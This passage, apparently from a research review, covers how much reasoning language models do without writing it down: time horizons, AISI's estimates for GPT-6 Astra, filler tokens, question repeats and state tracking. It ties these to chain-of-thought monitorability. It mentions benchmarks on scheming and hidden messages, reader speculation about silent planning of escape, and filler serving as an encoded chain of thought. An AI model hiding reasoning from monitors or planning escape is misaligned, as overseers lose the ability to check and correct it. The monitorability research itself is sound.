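where // means dividing and rounding down. The innermost product is −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, so the answer is 133 + 1,901 = 2,034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the previous result, and only the first bracket can be worked out separately.

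The table shows the percentage of correct immediate answers on both sets, without repeats or filler tokens.

| Model | Competition problems | Generated arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2 | 15.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7 | 6.1 |

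The seven models rank in the same order on both sets. Greenblatt notes that the competition problems are fairly heavy on arithmetic, so their horizon may partly measure mental calculation.

OpenAI's models improved unevenly over several years. In a smaller run of the arithmetic test, GPT-3.5 got 7% right, GPT-4 11% and GPT-4o 15%. GPT-5.1 was still at 16%, and GPT-5.2 reached 25%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 53%.

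Greenblatt gives no horizons for the weakest models. They mostly fail problems that take a student more than half a minute, and his set has too few shorter problems to show where they begin to succeed. He also doubts that Opus 4.5 can estimate how long people take on problems that short.

If students need twice as long as Opus 4.5 estimated, every model's horizon is twice as long as measured, though the ratio between any two models stays the same. Opus 4.5 also took the test after estimating the times. If it gave longer times to the problems it was more likely to get wrong, its accuracy would fall smoothly with estimated time even if students found other problems hard. Timing a few dozen students on a sample of the problems would show whether this happened.

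### AISI's mathematics figures for Astra

AISI tested Astra before its release in September 2026 and estimated a mathematics horizon of 30 minutes. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes two reservations from the document OpenAI published with the model. AISI had limited time for the test, and the estimate may be too high because Astra might have seen the problems in training. According to the essay, Astra's general ability would have suggested a horizon of five to nine minutes.

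These doubts are more about the size of the jump than about whether performance improved. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, summed up the finding by writing that Astra can solve "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning", according to the technology news site The Stack.

By December, AISI had raised its estimate to 40 minutes, the figure 凤凰网科技 reported, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the December figures, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

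凤凰网科技 doesn't explain why the estimate went from 30 to 40 minutes. AISI may have used different problems or had more time to test. The difference is small compared with the gap between Astra and its predecessors. On the logistic curve with b at 0.7, a model with a 40-minute horizon would solve 50% of 40-minute problems, one with a 30-minute horizon would solve 43%, and one with a 6-minute horizon would solve only 13%.

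A separate test supports a figure in this range. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a benchmark called ryan_math, which appears to be Greenblatt's competition set without the ten problems he used as examples. Astra got 77% of the 897 problems right, and filler tokens raised its score further. The testers estimated Astra's horizon on these problems at 24 minutes, with a 95% interval of 17 to 41 minutes, which includes both of AISI's figures.

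The testers obtained the interval by repeatedly redrawing the questions at random and refitting the curve, while allowing for errors in the human times. The 24 minutes is the middle result of these fits. A single fit to all the questions gives 15 minutes, which is outside the interval, probably because errors in the times flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls from 77% to 50% over a wider range of times. The testers recommend relying on the interval when it disagrees with the single fit.

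The narrow interval is also some evidence against memorisation, because it implies that accuracy on the competition problems fell clearly with human time. This is the pattern Greenblatt looks for in a model that works problems out. On A-level exam questions with written answers, Astra's accuracy was almost the same, 78%, but it hardly depended on how long a question takes people. The curve therefore has no clear point at which it crosses 50%, and the interval runs from 4.8 hours to far beyond the longest task. AISI's problems could still have been in Astra's training data.

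If both models were tested on the same problems, the share answered directly rose from 45% for Opus 4.5 to 77% for Astra in less than a year, and the time horizon at least quadrupled. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) links such gains to better text prediction and to some changes in architecture.

### When a model is too good for the test

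The Astra test covered 37 benchmarks, some of them in mathematics. Other subjects include science, coding, logic puzzles, hidden messages and spotting sabotage. In 31 of the benchmarks the answer is a single token, and in the other six the model writes something longer, such as a program. Every benchmark had equal weight in the overall fit, however many questions it had.

The fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours on the 31 short-answer benchmarks, but the testers don't believe this figure. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to make it fail. The fitted curve is therefore almost flat. Its slope, b, is about 0.19, so doubling the human time lowers the odds of a right answer by only about a sixth. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the suite. In 6.6% of the resamples, scores varied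 so little that the testers couldn't fit a curve.

METR had a milder form of the same problem. In its first set of tasks, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. A revised set reduced this to 2.3 times, and METR is still adding long tasks.

Astra's testers had no tasks with longer human times, so they added ten hypothetical benchmarks of 500 questions each, with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The table shows how this changed the result.

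| Benchmarks in the fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 31 short-answer | 2.5 hours | 1.0 min |
| 31 short-answer and 10 hypothetical | 18.7 min | 1.5 min |
| All 37 | 4.1 hours | 1.1 min |
| All 37 and 10 hypothetical | 25.4 min | 1.8 min |

They also estimated the horizon without the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied. This gave 9.2 minutes, which they consider too low because it leaves out the tasks Astra does best. They think the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

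A reader objected that if the fitted curve predicted zeros on long tasks, adding them would not change the result so much. The reader asked what other evidence supports assuming zeros. The testers replied that the curve isn't informative when a model gets nearly everything right. They also find it implausible that Astra could immediately answer problems that take people 32 hours, since it does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes.

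Their reply gives good reason to assume some zeros, but it doesn't establish how many. The testers used ten hypothetical benchmarks, almost a quarter of the 41 in the fit, and chose that number only to balance the ten on which Astra scored 98% or more. The next table gives the middle estimate of the 50% horizon for other choices, and each row shows the human time of the shortest hypothetical benchmark.

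| Shortest hypothetical tasks | 1 benchmark | 3 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 37 min | 18 min | 13 min |
| 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 39 min | 21 min | 16 min |
| 8 hours | 1.3 hours | 47 min | 28 min | 21 min |
| 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 60 min | 36 min | 28 min |

The number of benchmarks matters more than their length. The range of 15 to 40 minutes is therefore a considered guess, and measuring it would require real long tasks.

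The 80% horizon hardly depends on these choices. It stays between 1 and 2 minutes in all four fits because the suite has plenty of real tasks around the length where the curve crosses 80%. Its 95% interval for the short-answer benchmarks is 29 seconds to 4.5 minutes with the hypothetical tasks, and 5 seconds to 5.5 minutes without them. One to two minutes is the better-supported estimate of how long a task Astra can do reliably without writing anything down, at least for this mix of tasks.

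### Seconds on one benchmark, hours on another

The overall horizon also hides large differences between benchmarks. The testers could estimate a separate horizon for 16 of the 37 benchmarks. On 13 others, Astra's scores varied too little to estimate one, and on the remaining eight, the interval's upper end was more than 100 times its lower end. The most extreme interval, for a test with only 36 questions, ran from zero to 321 hours.

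Among the 16 usable benchmarks, the horizon ranges from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage. It is below 3 minutes on eight of them. The table lists six benchmarks that aren't logic puzzles and have horizons above or close to 3 minutes.

| Benchmark | Score | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting sabotage from another model's actions | 54% | 2.6 hours | 1.7 to 4.8 hours |
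| Decoding hidden messages | 85% | 1.7 hours | 27 min to 37 hours |
| Linguistics olympiad problems | 52% | 32 min | 17 min to 1.5 hours |
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 min | 17 to 41 min |
| Writing shell commands | 85% | 13 min | 6 min to 4.2 hours |
| Abstract grid patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 55% | 5.7 min | 2.6 min to 1.6 hours |

Astra's score on the sabotage test is the share of sabotage it caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless records. The score is almost the same as on the grid patterns, but the horizon is 27 times as long because people need much longer for the sabotage records. Astra's overall horizon would be longer on a suite with more monitoring tasks and shorter on one with more puzzles. METR likewise found that the growth of its horizons depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

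### Why minutes do not convert into steps

Human working time mixes serial and parallel work, and it also includes time spent reading, recalling facts and following ideas that lead nowhere. A person reviewing a long record of actions has to read it line by line, whereas a model processes all of it in parallel. This may be why Astra's longest horizon is on the sabotage test.

Knowledge has a similar effect. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the lower end of Astra's interval is 11 hours. A scientist from another field might spend an afternoon learning enough to answer one of these questions, while a model that has memorized the relevant fact may need only a lookup or two.

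Human working time should measure serial work more closely in mathematics, which Greenblatt considers more serial than most other mental tasks. But two of the problems he lists at three to four minutes have very different structures.

One problem is to find the area of a symmetrical trapezoid with legs of 30 cm, diagonals of 40 cm and a longer base of 50 cm. Nearly every step of the solution depends on the one before. A leg, a diagonal and the longer base form a right-angled triangle, because 30² + 40² = 50², so the height is 30 × 40 / 50 = 24 cm. Given this height, each leg covers 18 cm of the longer base. The shorter base is therefore 50 − 36 = 14 cm, and the area is 24 × (50 + 14) / 2 = 768 cm².

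The other is the palindrome problem. A three-digit palindrome has the form ABA, and it is a multiple of 11 when 2A − B is 0 or 11. For each first digit from 1 to 9, at most one middle digit works. The nine cases are independent, so a model could check them in parallel and then count the eight that succeed (5 is the exception).

Opus 4.5 solved the trapezoid problem but failed the palindrome problem. If serial depth were the only difficulty, the opposite result would be more likely. The model may have recognised the 3-4-5 triangle, which is common in textbook exercises, or made a counting error on the palindromes. Two problems are too few to distinguish between such explanations.

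The relationship between minutes of human working time and serial steps also varies between models. A model whose time horizon is four times as long need not have about four times the depth, because better training can improve immediate answers without adding a layer, as the experiments on two-hop questions showed. The serial depth that Sheffield and colleagues calculate is a proxy for how much unwritten serial reasoning an architecture allows, whereas a time horizon depends on what the model has learned to do with that depth.

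A horizon does not measure thinking time, and a model's overall horizon may not carry over to planning. On the Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to test planning, Astra's horizon was 17 seconds. Two readers of the Astra test assumed that the overall horizon does carry over. One argued that even four minutes of silent planning would be enough for a person to consider escaping and to find harmless-looking ways to explore it. The other thought that 15 to 60 minutes would still be too short for ambitious long-term plans.

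## Filler tokens and repeated questions

A tester can give a model more room to compute without letting it write any reasoning. They can put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer, or repeat the question several times. Neither method adds information. Models from 2023 did no better with filler, but many newer models do. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to almost 90%.

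### More positions, the same number of layers

The layers process every token in the prompt, including filler dots, and later positions can attend to the results. A puzzle in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) shows how this could help. The model gets a list of numbers and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero. Addition is digit by digit, without carrying, so 73 + 27 = 90.

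For example, the list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27 contains six pairs of entries, so six dots after the list give each pair its own position.

| Position | Layer 1 adds a pair | Layer 2 looks for the number that would make zero |
|---|---|---|
| Dot 1 | A + B = 11 | 99, not in the list |
| Dot 2 | A + C = 74 | 36, not in the list |
| Dot 3 | A + D = 28 | 82, not in the list |
| Dot 4 | B + C = 83 | 27, which is D |
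| Dot 5 | B + D = 37 | 73, which is C |
| Dot 6 | C + D = 90 | 10, which is B |

In layer 3, the answer position attends to all six dots, finds a match and outputs "true". A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs, so it needs 66 dots but still only three layers.

The dots don't help a model complete a chain of dependent steps that is longer than its stack of layers. The tester chooses the filler before the pass starts, so no result from the top layer at one dot can return to the bottom layer at the next. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) explains this in terms of width and depth. With K tokens in the prompt and M filler tokens, each layer does K + M computations in parallel, but the depth stays at L layers. M tokens of written reasoning would raise the depth to roughly M × L.

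London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that filler tokens let transformers that store each number in a constant number of bits compute functions they otherwise cannot. They also proved that, for any number of layers, a deeper model of this kind can compute functions that models with that many layers cannot, even if the shallower models get a number of filler tokens polynomial in the input length.

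Repeating the question adds positions too, and it helps with the restriction that a position can't attend to later ones, because every word in the second copy can attend to the whole question in the first. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved for a slightly idealised transformer that enough blank tokens fully make up for this restriction. An ordinary model with ℓ layers can match an ℓ-layer model that attends in both directions, given ℓ stretches of blank tokens, each as long as the input.

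Extra positions can therefore sometimes reduce the number of layers a task needs. Chen and colleagues designed a task to block pointer doubling. Ordinary models need about one layer per step on this task, but models whose attention works in both directions need only about log L layers for L steps. With enough padding, an ordinary model should also need only about log L layers. The padding would let it solve the task in fewer serial steps without making the model any deeper.

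### Models that had to learn to use filler

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps only because it gives a model more computation. They replaced the reasoning with "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest chain of thought they had collected for the question. The filler tokens didn't help. Pfau and colleagues report the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and mathematics tests.

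Goyal and colleagues suspected that models must be trained with filler tokens to benefit from them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text with a special pause token inserted at random places, then fine-tuned it on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. It beat a model trained without pauses on eight of the nine tasks. It scored 18 points higher on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and 8 points higher on a common-sense test, but accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and some scores fell. Adding periods before the answer did not help a model that had never trained with pauses.

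Pfau and colleagues got a cleaner result on the puzzle about three numbers, using four-layer models with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch. On lists of 12 numbers, the models with dots got 100% right. The models without dots got 66%, which is close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as long. On lists of six, the models didn't need the dots.

Learning to use the dots was hard, however. Half of the training examples had to include the sums of all the pairs, a method that the models could then carry out in parallel across the dots. Models trained only on dots did no better than models without them. Models trained on reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones also failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Most reasoning that people write down is of this kind, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from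 filler.

### Counting to 300 in deployed models

By late 2025 this had changed. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt gave models his 907 competition problems in three forms: stated once, stated once and followed by a count from 1 to 300, or stated five times in a row. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, none of the models was specially trained for this. The table shows the percentage of correct immediate answers.

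| Model | Question once | Count to 300 | Question five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2 | not tested | 21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |

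Opus 3, from early 2024, was the first model with a measurable gain. Greenblatt thinks models start to benefit from repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, above which repeats lengthen the no-CoT time horizon by a factor of about 1.3. OpenAI's models crossed the threshold late, and GPT-5.1 gained nothing.

The gains were larger on generated arithmetic, where Opus 4.5 went from 46% to 60% with ten copies of the problem. A single extra copy raised it to 55%, and 40 copies were no better than ten. Filler can also lower scores. On the same arithmetic, a count to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68%.

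Greenblatt says his results on both sets of problems would look the same if filler helped only with arithmetic. His results on questions about chained facts suggest that it also helps with other reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, adding a count to 300 as filler raised Opus 4's accuracy from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions, which require recalling facts but no arithmetic.

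Repeating the question can help where filler does not. On the competition problems, Qwen3 235B gained 4 points from five copies but only 1 from the filler count, which could be chance. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models from around early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o. Doubling the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly worsened them. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so for these models the benefit came from the second copy. The gains on multiple-choice tests were larger when the options came before the question, as expected if the second copy lets the model process the options after seeing the question. The largest gain was in finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%. These models could write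 a few words before answering, so the test limited reasoning to a single forward pass less strictly than Greenblatt's did.

Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no effect from repeating only the question on three reading-comprehension datasets.

### Does the filler just signal that care is expected?

Greenblatt's prompt explained that the count would give the model "extra space to process the problem". A reader objected that this explanation might raise the score just by signalling that a correct answer matters, in which case the extra positions would be irrelevant. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5, which scored 45.2% without filler and 51.1% with it. The score was 50.4% when he kept the filler but removed the explanation, 51.1% when he described the numbers as distractors, and 45.8% when he promised filler but left it out.

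The wording therefore makes little difference, at least for this model. The numbers themselves could still act as a cue, but a cue should also work before the question, and Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found no gain from filler placed there. They studied two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose open weights also let them examine what the layers compute at the dots.

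One task is to add two remembered numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the first number became readable at the first few dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the correct sum was not.

To check that the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the stored results at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second. In 13% of cases, the model gave that answer. A general signal to be careful could not have this effect, because it would contain nothing specific to the first question.

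This doesn't settle the matter for every model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) blocked Qwen3 235B's filler tokens from attending to anything before them, so the model could not have used them to work on the question. The gain from filler remained on multiplication problems without examples. They suggest that the filler may shift attention or positions in some useful way.

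They also tried 17 kinds of filler on this model and found that the kinds that hurt most without examples helped most with ten examples. Another Qwen model multiplied correctly about 90% of the time, but its accuracy fell to almost zero after a list of animals or colours because it wrote at length instead of keeping to the short answer format. Some of filler's effects, good and bad, are therefore ordinary sensitivity to the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 responded more consistently, with nearly all 17 kinds helping and none hurting.

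### Filler in GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* added counts of different lengths as filler to some of its benchmarks. The table gives Astra's accuracy without filler in percent, then the change with filler in percentage points, after correcting for guesses.

| Benchmark | No filler | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1 | +2.1 | +6.5 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
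| GPQA Diamond | 89.4 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Multi-hop lookup | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strategic scheming, numerical answers | 92.5 | −14.2 | −12.3 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

With 500 filler tokens, Astra got fewer than half as many competition problems wrong as it did without filler. The 95% interval for the gain is 10.0 to 14.6 points. The testers also added a sentence about the filler to their instructions and didn't test its effect separately. That sentence can't explain much of the gain, because it was also included with 10 filler tokens, and the gain was six times as large with 500.

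Astra already solved all of the lookup benchmark, which goes up to ten hops, so filler tokens could not raise its score. The fall on the scheming benchmark is harder to explain, and the testers offer no explanation. That benchmark has only 106 questions, but the fall with up to 100 filler tokens is too large to be chance.

### What a gain says about the task

These gains don't contradict the limit that He and colleagues proved for models with filler in place of reasoning, because the models had not reached it. If Astra solves a problem with 500 filler tokens but fails without them, it already had enough layers for the problem. Without the filler, it lacked enough parallel computation, another chance to process the question, or the right cue.

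An improvement from filler tokens does not show that a problem splits into independent parts. Brauer and colleagues tested chains of equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for the value of 3da − 79. The model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in that order, yet filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with and without filler, so the model seems to have worked through the chain once across its layers in both cases, using more positions when filler was present. Brauer and colleagues base this on averaged pictures from a single task.

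Width may help with such a chain partly because each step contains parallel work. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, none of which depends on another, and Opus 4.5 gained 10 points on such multiplications when Baherwani and colleagues added a count to 100. This explanation is less convincing for chained facts. A reader of Redwood Research's blog proposed that repeats either make the task more prominent or let the model make many unreliable attempts in parallel, with the right answer coming up more often than any single wrong one. The second idea would fit the finding that two-hop answers can fail because the first lookup finishes too late. With hundreds of positions, the model would have a better chance of finding the bridge entity early enough at one of them, but nobody has tested this.

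Models can also write the filler themselves. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to do this, it complied in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%. Each number the model writes starts a new pass, but a fixed count carries no results from one pass to the next. If the model chose its filler based on what it had computed so far, the filler would be an encoded chain of thought, and the limit on serial depth would no longer apply.

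The absence of a gain is much weaker evidence about a task than a gain is. GPT-4o gained nothing on problems where Opus 4 gained 7 points, and there is no reason to think the problems are serial for one model and parallel for the other. The models that Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone stayed near chance on a puzzle that takes three layers, although the models had four.

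## Tracking a state through successive updates

A ball is under the first of five cups in a row. Someone swaps two cups at a time, eight times, and asks where the ball is. Each swap is easy to follow, and the task requires no factual recall, but the effect of each swap on the ball depends on where the earlier swaps left it. A language model that reads the list of swaps and must answer immediately has to work out the ball's final position in one forward pass.

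Researchers call this state tracking. A model does the same kind of work when it reconstructs a chess position from a list of moves, predicts what a program will print, or keeps track of who holds which object in a story. One advantage of testing with cups is that memorization helps less. *MET-Bench* (2025), which tests models on both chess and a shell game, points out that many models have trained on chess games in standard notation but probably not on its shell game.

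### Merging the swaps first

Suppose the eight swaps exchange the cups in positions 1–2, 2–3, 4–5, 3–4, 1–5, 2–4, 1–3 and 2–5. A player who follows the ball from position 1 sees it at 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 2, 2 and finally 5. A transformer that worked this way would need at least one layer per swap.

The model can also combine swaps before computing the ball's position. Each row below shows where a ball ends up from each of the five starting positions.

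| Swaps merged | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 and 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 to 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 to 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first round fills in the top four rows at the same time. Swap 1 moves a ball from 1 to 2 and swap 2 moves it on to 3, so the first entry is 3. The second round merges these rows in pairs. The first two swaps take the ball from 1 to 3, and the next two take it from 3 to 4. The third round merges the two halves. The first half takes the ball from 1 to 4 and the second half takes it from 4 to 5, the same answer as before.

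This method is an associative scan. It works because the swaps can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. As with pointer doubling, doubling the number of swaps adds only one round. But every merged rule has to cover all five positions, whereas a player following the ball has to remember only one. A round can also take several layers in practice, as it did in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments.

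### Why five cups are harder than a light switch

Some update rules don't need more rounds for longer sequences. If each press of a switch toggles a lamp between on and off, only the number of presses matters. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that one layer is enough for this. Attention counts the presses, and the MLP determines whether the count is odd or even (its parity). If the lamp instead has separate "on" and "off" buttons, only the last press matters, and attention can look it up directly.

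The order of updates matters more when tracking the position of someone who walks left and right along a corridor and stays put on bumping into a wall. But Liu and colleagues found that a slightly idealised transformer can do this with two layers, however long the corridor or the walk. It uses attention to find the last time the walker was at a wall, then adds the later steps to that wall's position.

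They also proved a general result, based on a theorem from the 1960s by Krohn and Rhodes. Many update rules break down into counters and simple resettable memories, which a transformer can stack in a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not the number of updates. Three cups are one such case. One parity and one count modulo three are enough to track them, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025).

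With five cups, the parity of the swaps is still easy to separate out, and it narrows the 120 possible arrangements to 60, but the rule for moving among those 60 doesn't break down into simpler parts. In 1986, David Barrington proved that combining permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is complete for NC1, the class for circuits of logarithmic depth. This means that every other problem in the class, such as evaluating a logical formula or simulating any machine with a finite number of states, can be solved by translating it simply into a problem of combining such permutations. If a fixed number of layers were enough to track five cups through any number of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

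Asking where only one ball is doesn't make the problem easier in this sense, because five copies of the model, each following a different cup, would together give the whole arrangement.

The scan also works for five cups, so the model still doesn't need a separate layer for each update. Liu and colleagues proved that the scan works for any machine with a finite number of states, so a model with a fixed number of layers doesn't have to fail until the sequence of updates exceeds some length.

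### What transformers learn when they train on such tasks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether transformers learn these shallow solutions in training. They trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 update rules, using sequences of 100 updates. For every rule, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy, although the harder rules needed more layers. In a version much like the cup game, where the model learned only the position of one of five objects, accuracy was 99.6%. Training was unstable, however, and in some runs accuracy rose and then fell.

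The solutions also generalized poorly. Models that had learned parity from sequences with about as many ones as zeros made more mistakes when the proportion changed, especially when the number of ones was unusual. These errors would be expected from a model that counts the ones and has learned which counts are odd. The total would not affect a model that flipped a bit at each step. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

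*Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) reports a similar gap between the solutions that exist and those that training produces. In theory, about six layers should be enough for sequences of 64 steps. Training produced an accurate solution for more than half of the automata tested, but not always at that depth.

He and colleagues measured how many successive permutations of five objects a transformer can track. During training, they gave it the correct arrangement after every step. With eight layers, it tracked the roughly 110 permutations mentioned earlier, with four layers about 30, and with two layers about 8. From two to four layers, the length roughly doubles with each added layer, as it would in an associative scan. It grows more slowly after that, but the sequences had at most 128 steps, which may have limited the largest model's result.

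### Two algorithms for permutations

A correct answer doesn't show how a model got it, so Li and colleagues examined models' internals. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on a million sequences of 100 permutations, of either three or five objects, to give the arrangement after every step. They then predicted what the internals would look like if a model used each of four methods: applying one permutation per layer, applying all of them in a fixed number of layers, an associative scan, or a scan that starts from parity. The trained models consistently matched one of the two scans.

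One test used activation patching. The researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original activations at the first few positions of one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In low layers, restoring a short stretch was enough. The required stretch roughly doubled with each step of the scan, because the effect of the first permutation had moved further along the sequence. If the model had applied one permutation per layer, the stretch would have grown by one position per layer.

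Probe results were consistent with this. Probes on higher layers could recover the final arrangement for much longer sequences than probes on lower layers. Attention in these models formed a rough tree, in which each layer attended to positions further back than the layer below did.

The other group of models first computed the parity of the arrangement. Some of their attention heads attended almost only to odd permutations, those made up of an odd number of swaps. Three objects have six possible arrangements, three of each parity. After about two layers, the probes gave the right arrangement a probability of about one third, so the models had computed only the parity by then. Higher layers used a scan to determine which of the three remaining arrangements was right.

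Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to roughly the length they had trained on, after which accuracy fell steeply. The models that used parity usually failed earlier. Beyond that point they often still got the parity right but not the arrangement, whereas in the plain-scan models the two failed together. A model's size had little effect on which method it learned. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the plain scan, and those trained from scratch tended to use parity. GPT-2 models were about evenly split, and changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed the method.

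A fixed-depth solution exists for three objects, but no model used it. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule out methods but cannot prove that a model uses exactly the method described. The experiments also do not show whether language models use a scan when they read an ordinary story.

### Objects in boxes, and the effect of code

In the most common test with ordinary language, the model reads a description of what each of seven boxes contains, followed by up to 12 operations such as "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2". It then states the contents of every box without writing down any intermediate states, though the full answer takes many forward passes.

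Earlier work by Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3 failed at this task while GPT-3.5 could do it to some extent, and they suspected that training on code made the difference. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this idea in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by comparing pairs of open models, one of which had been trained further on code. They grouped the results by the number of operations affecting each box, because a model can answer correctly about an untouched box just by copying. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model from the first Llama series scored 29% overall, but 98% on untouched boxes and 4% on the others.

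Extra code training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but did little for the smallest Llama 2 and for Gemma. DeepSeek's code model was trained on 2 trillion extra tokens, compared with 500 billion for the Llama models, so the amount of code may matter as well as model size. The best model, an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Code Llama, was right about 65% of the boxes whose contents had changed.

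Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain. Some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so this result is weaker evidence than the one for code. Kim and colleagues repeat the earlier suggestion that code helps because programmers must track the values of variables.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, question whether a model needs so much code or so many parameters. They wrote short stories in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places, and compared the probabilities a model gave to a correct and an incorrect ending, so the model didn't have to write out any reasoning. The accuracy of Pythia models rose from 54%, close to chance, with 70 million parameters to 90% with 12 billion, and the model with 410 million already performed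 at a human level. People scored 79% on the version where they chose between answers. They did worse when a story involved more objects and moves, but not when the story had mentioned the object longer ago. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes.

The stories are easier than the boxes in one important respect, because every question is about where one object ended up, and the answer is usually the last place the story puts it. Listing a box's contents requires checking every object that ever entered it. People also had only 40 seconds to read each story, while a model can attend to the whole text as it answers.

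Even the boxes task may not require step-by-step updating. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that language models gather the relevant operations in parallel at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes as they read. The models give a removed object a kind of tag that suppresses it everywhere, not only in the box it left. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of error from this shortcut, confirmed that the models make them, and partly fixed the problem by cancelling the tag.

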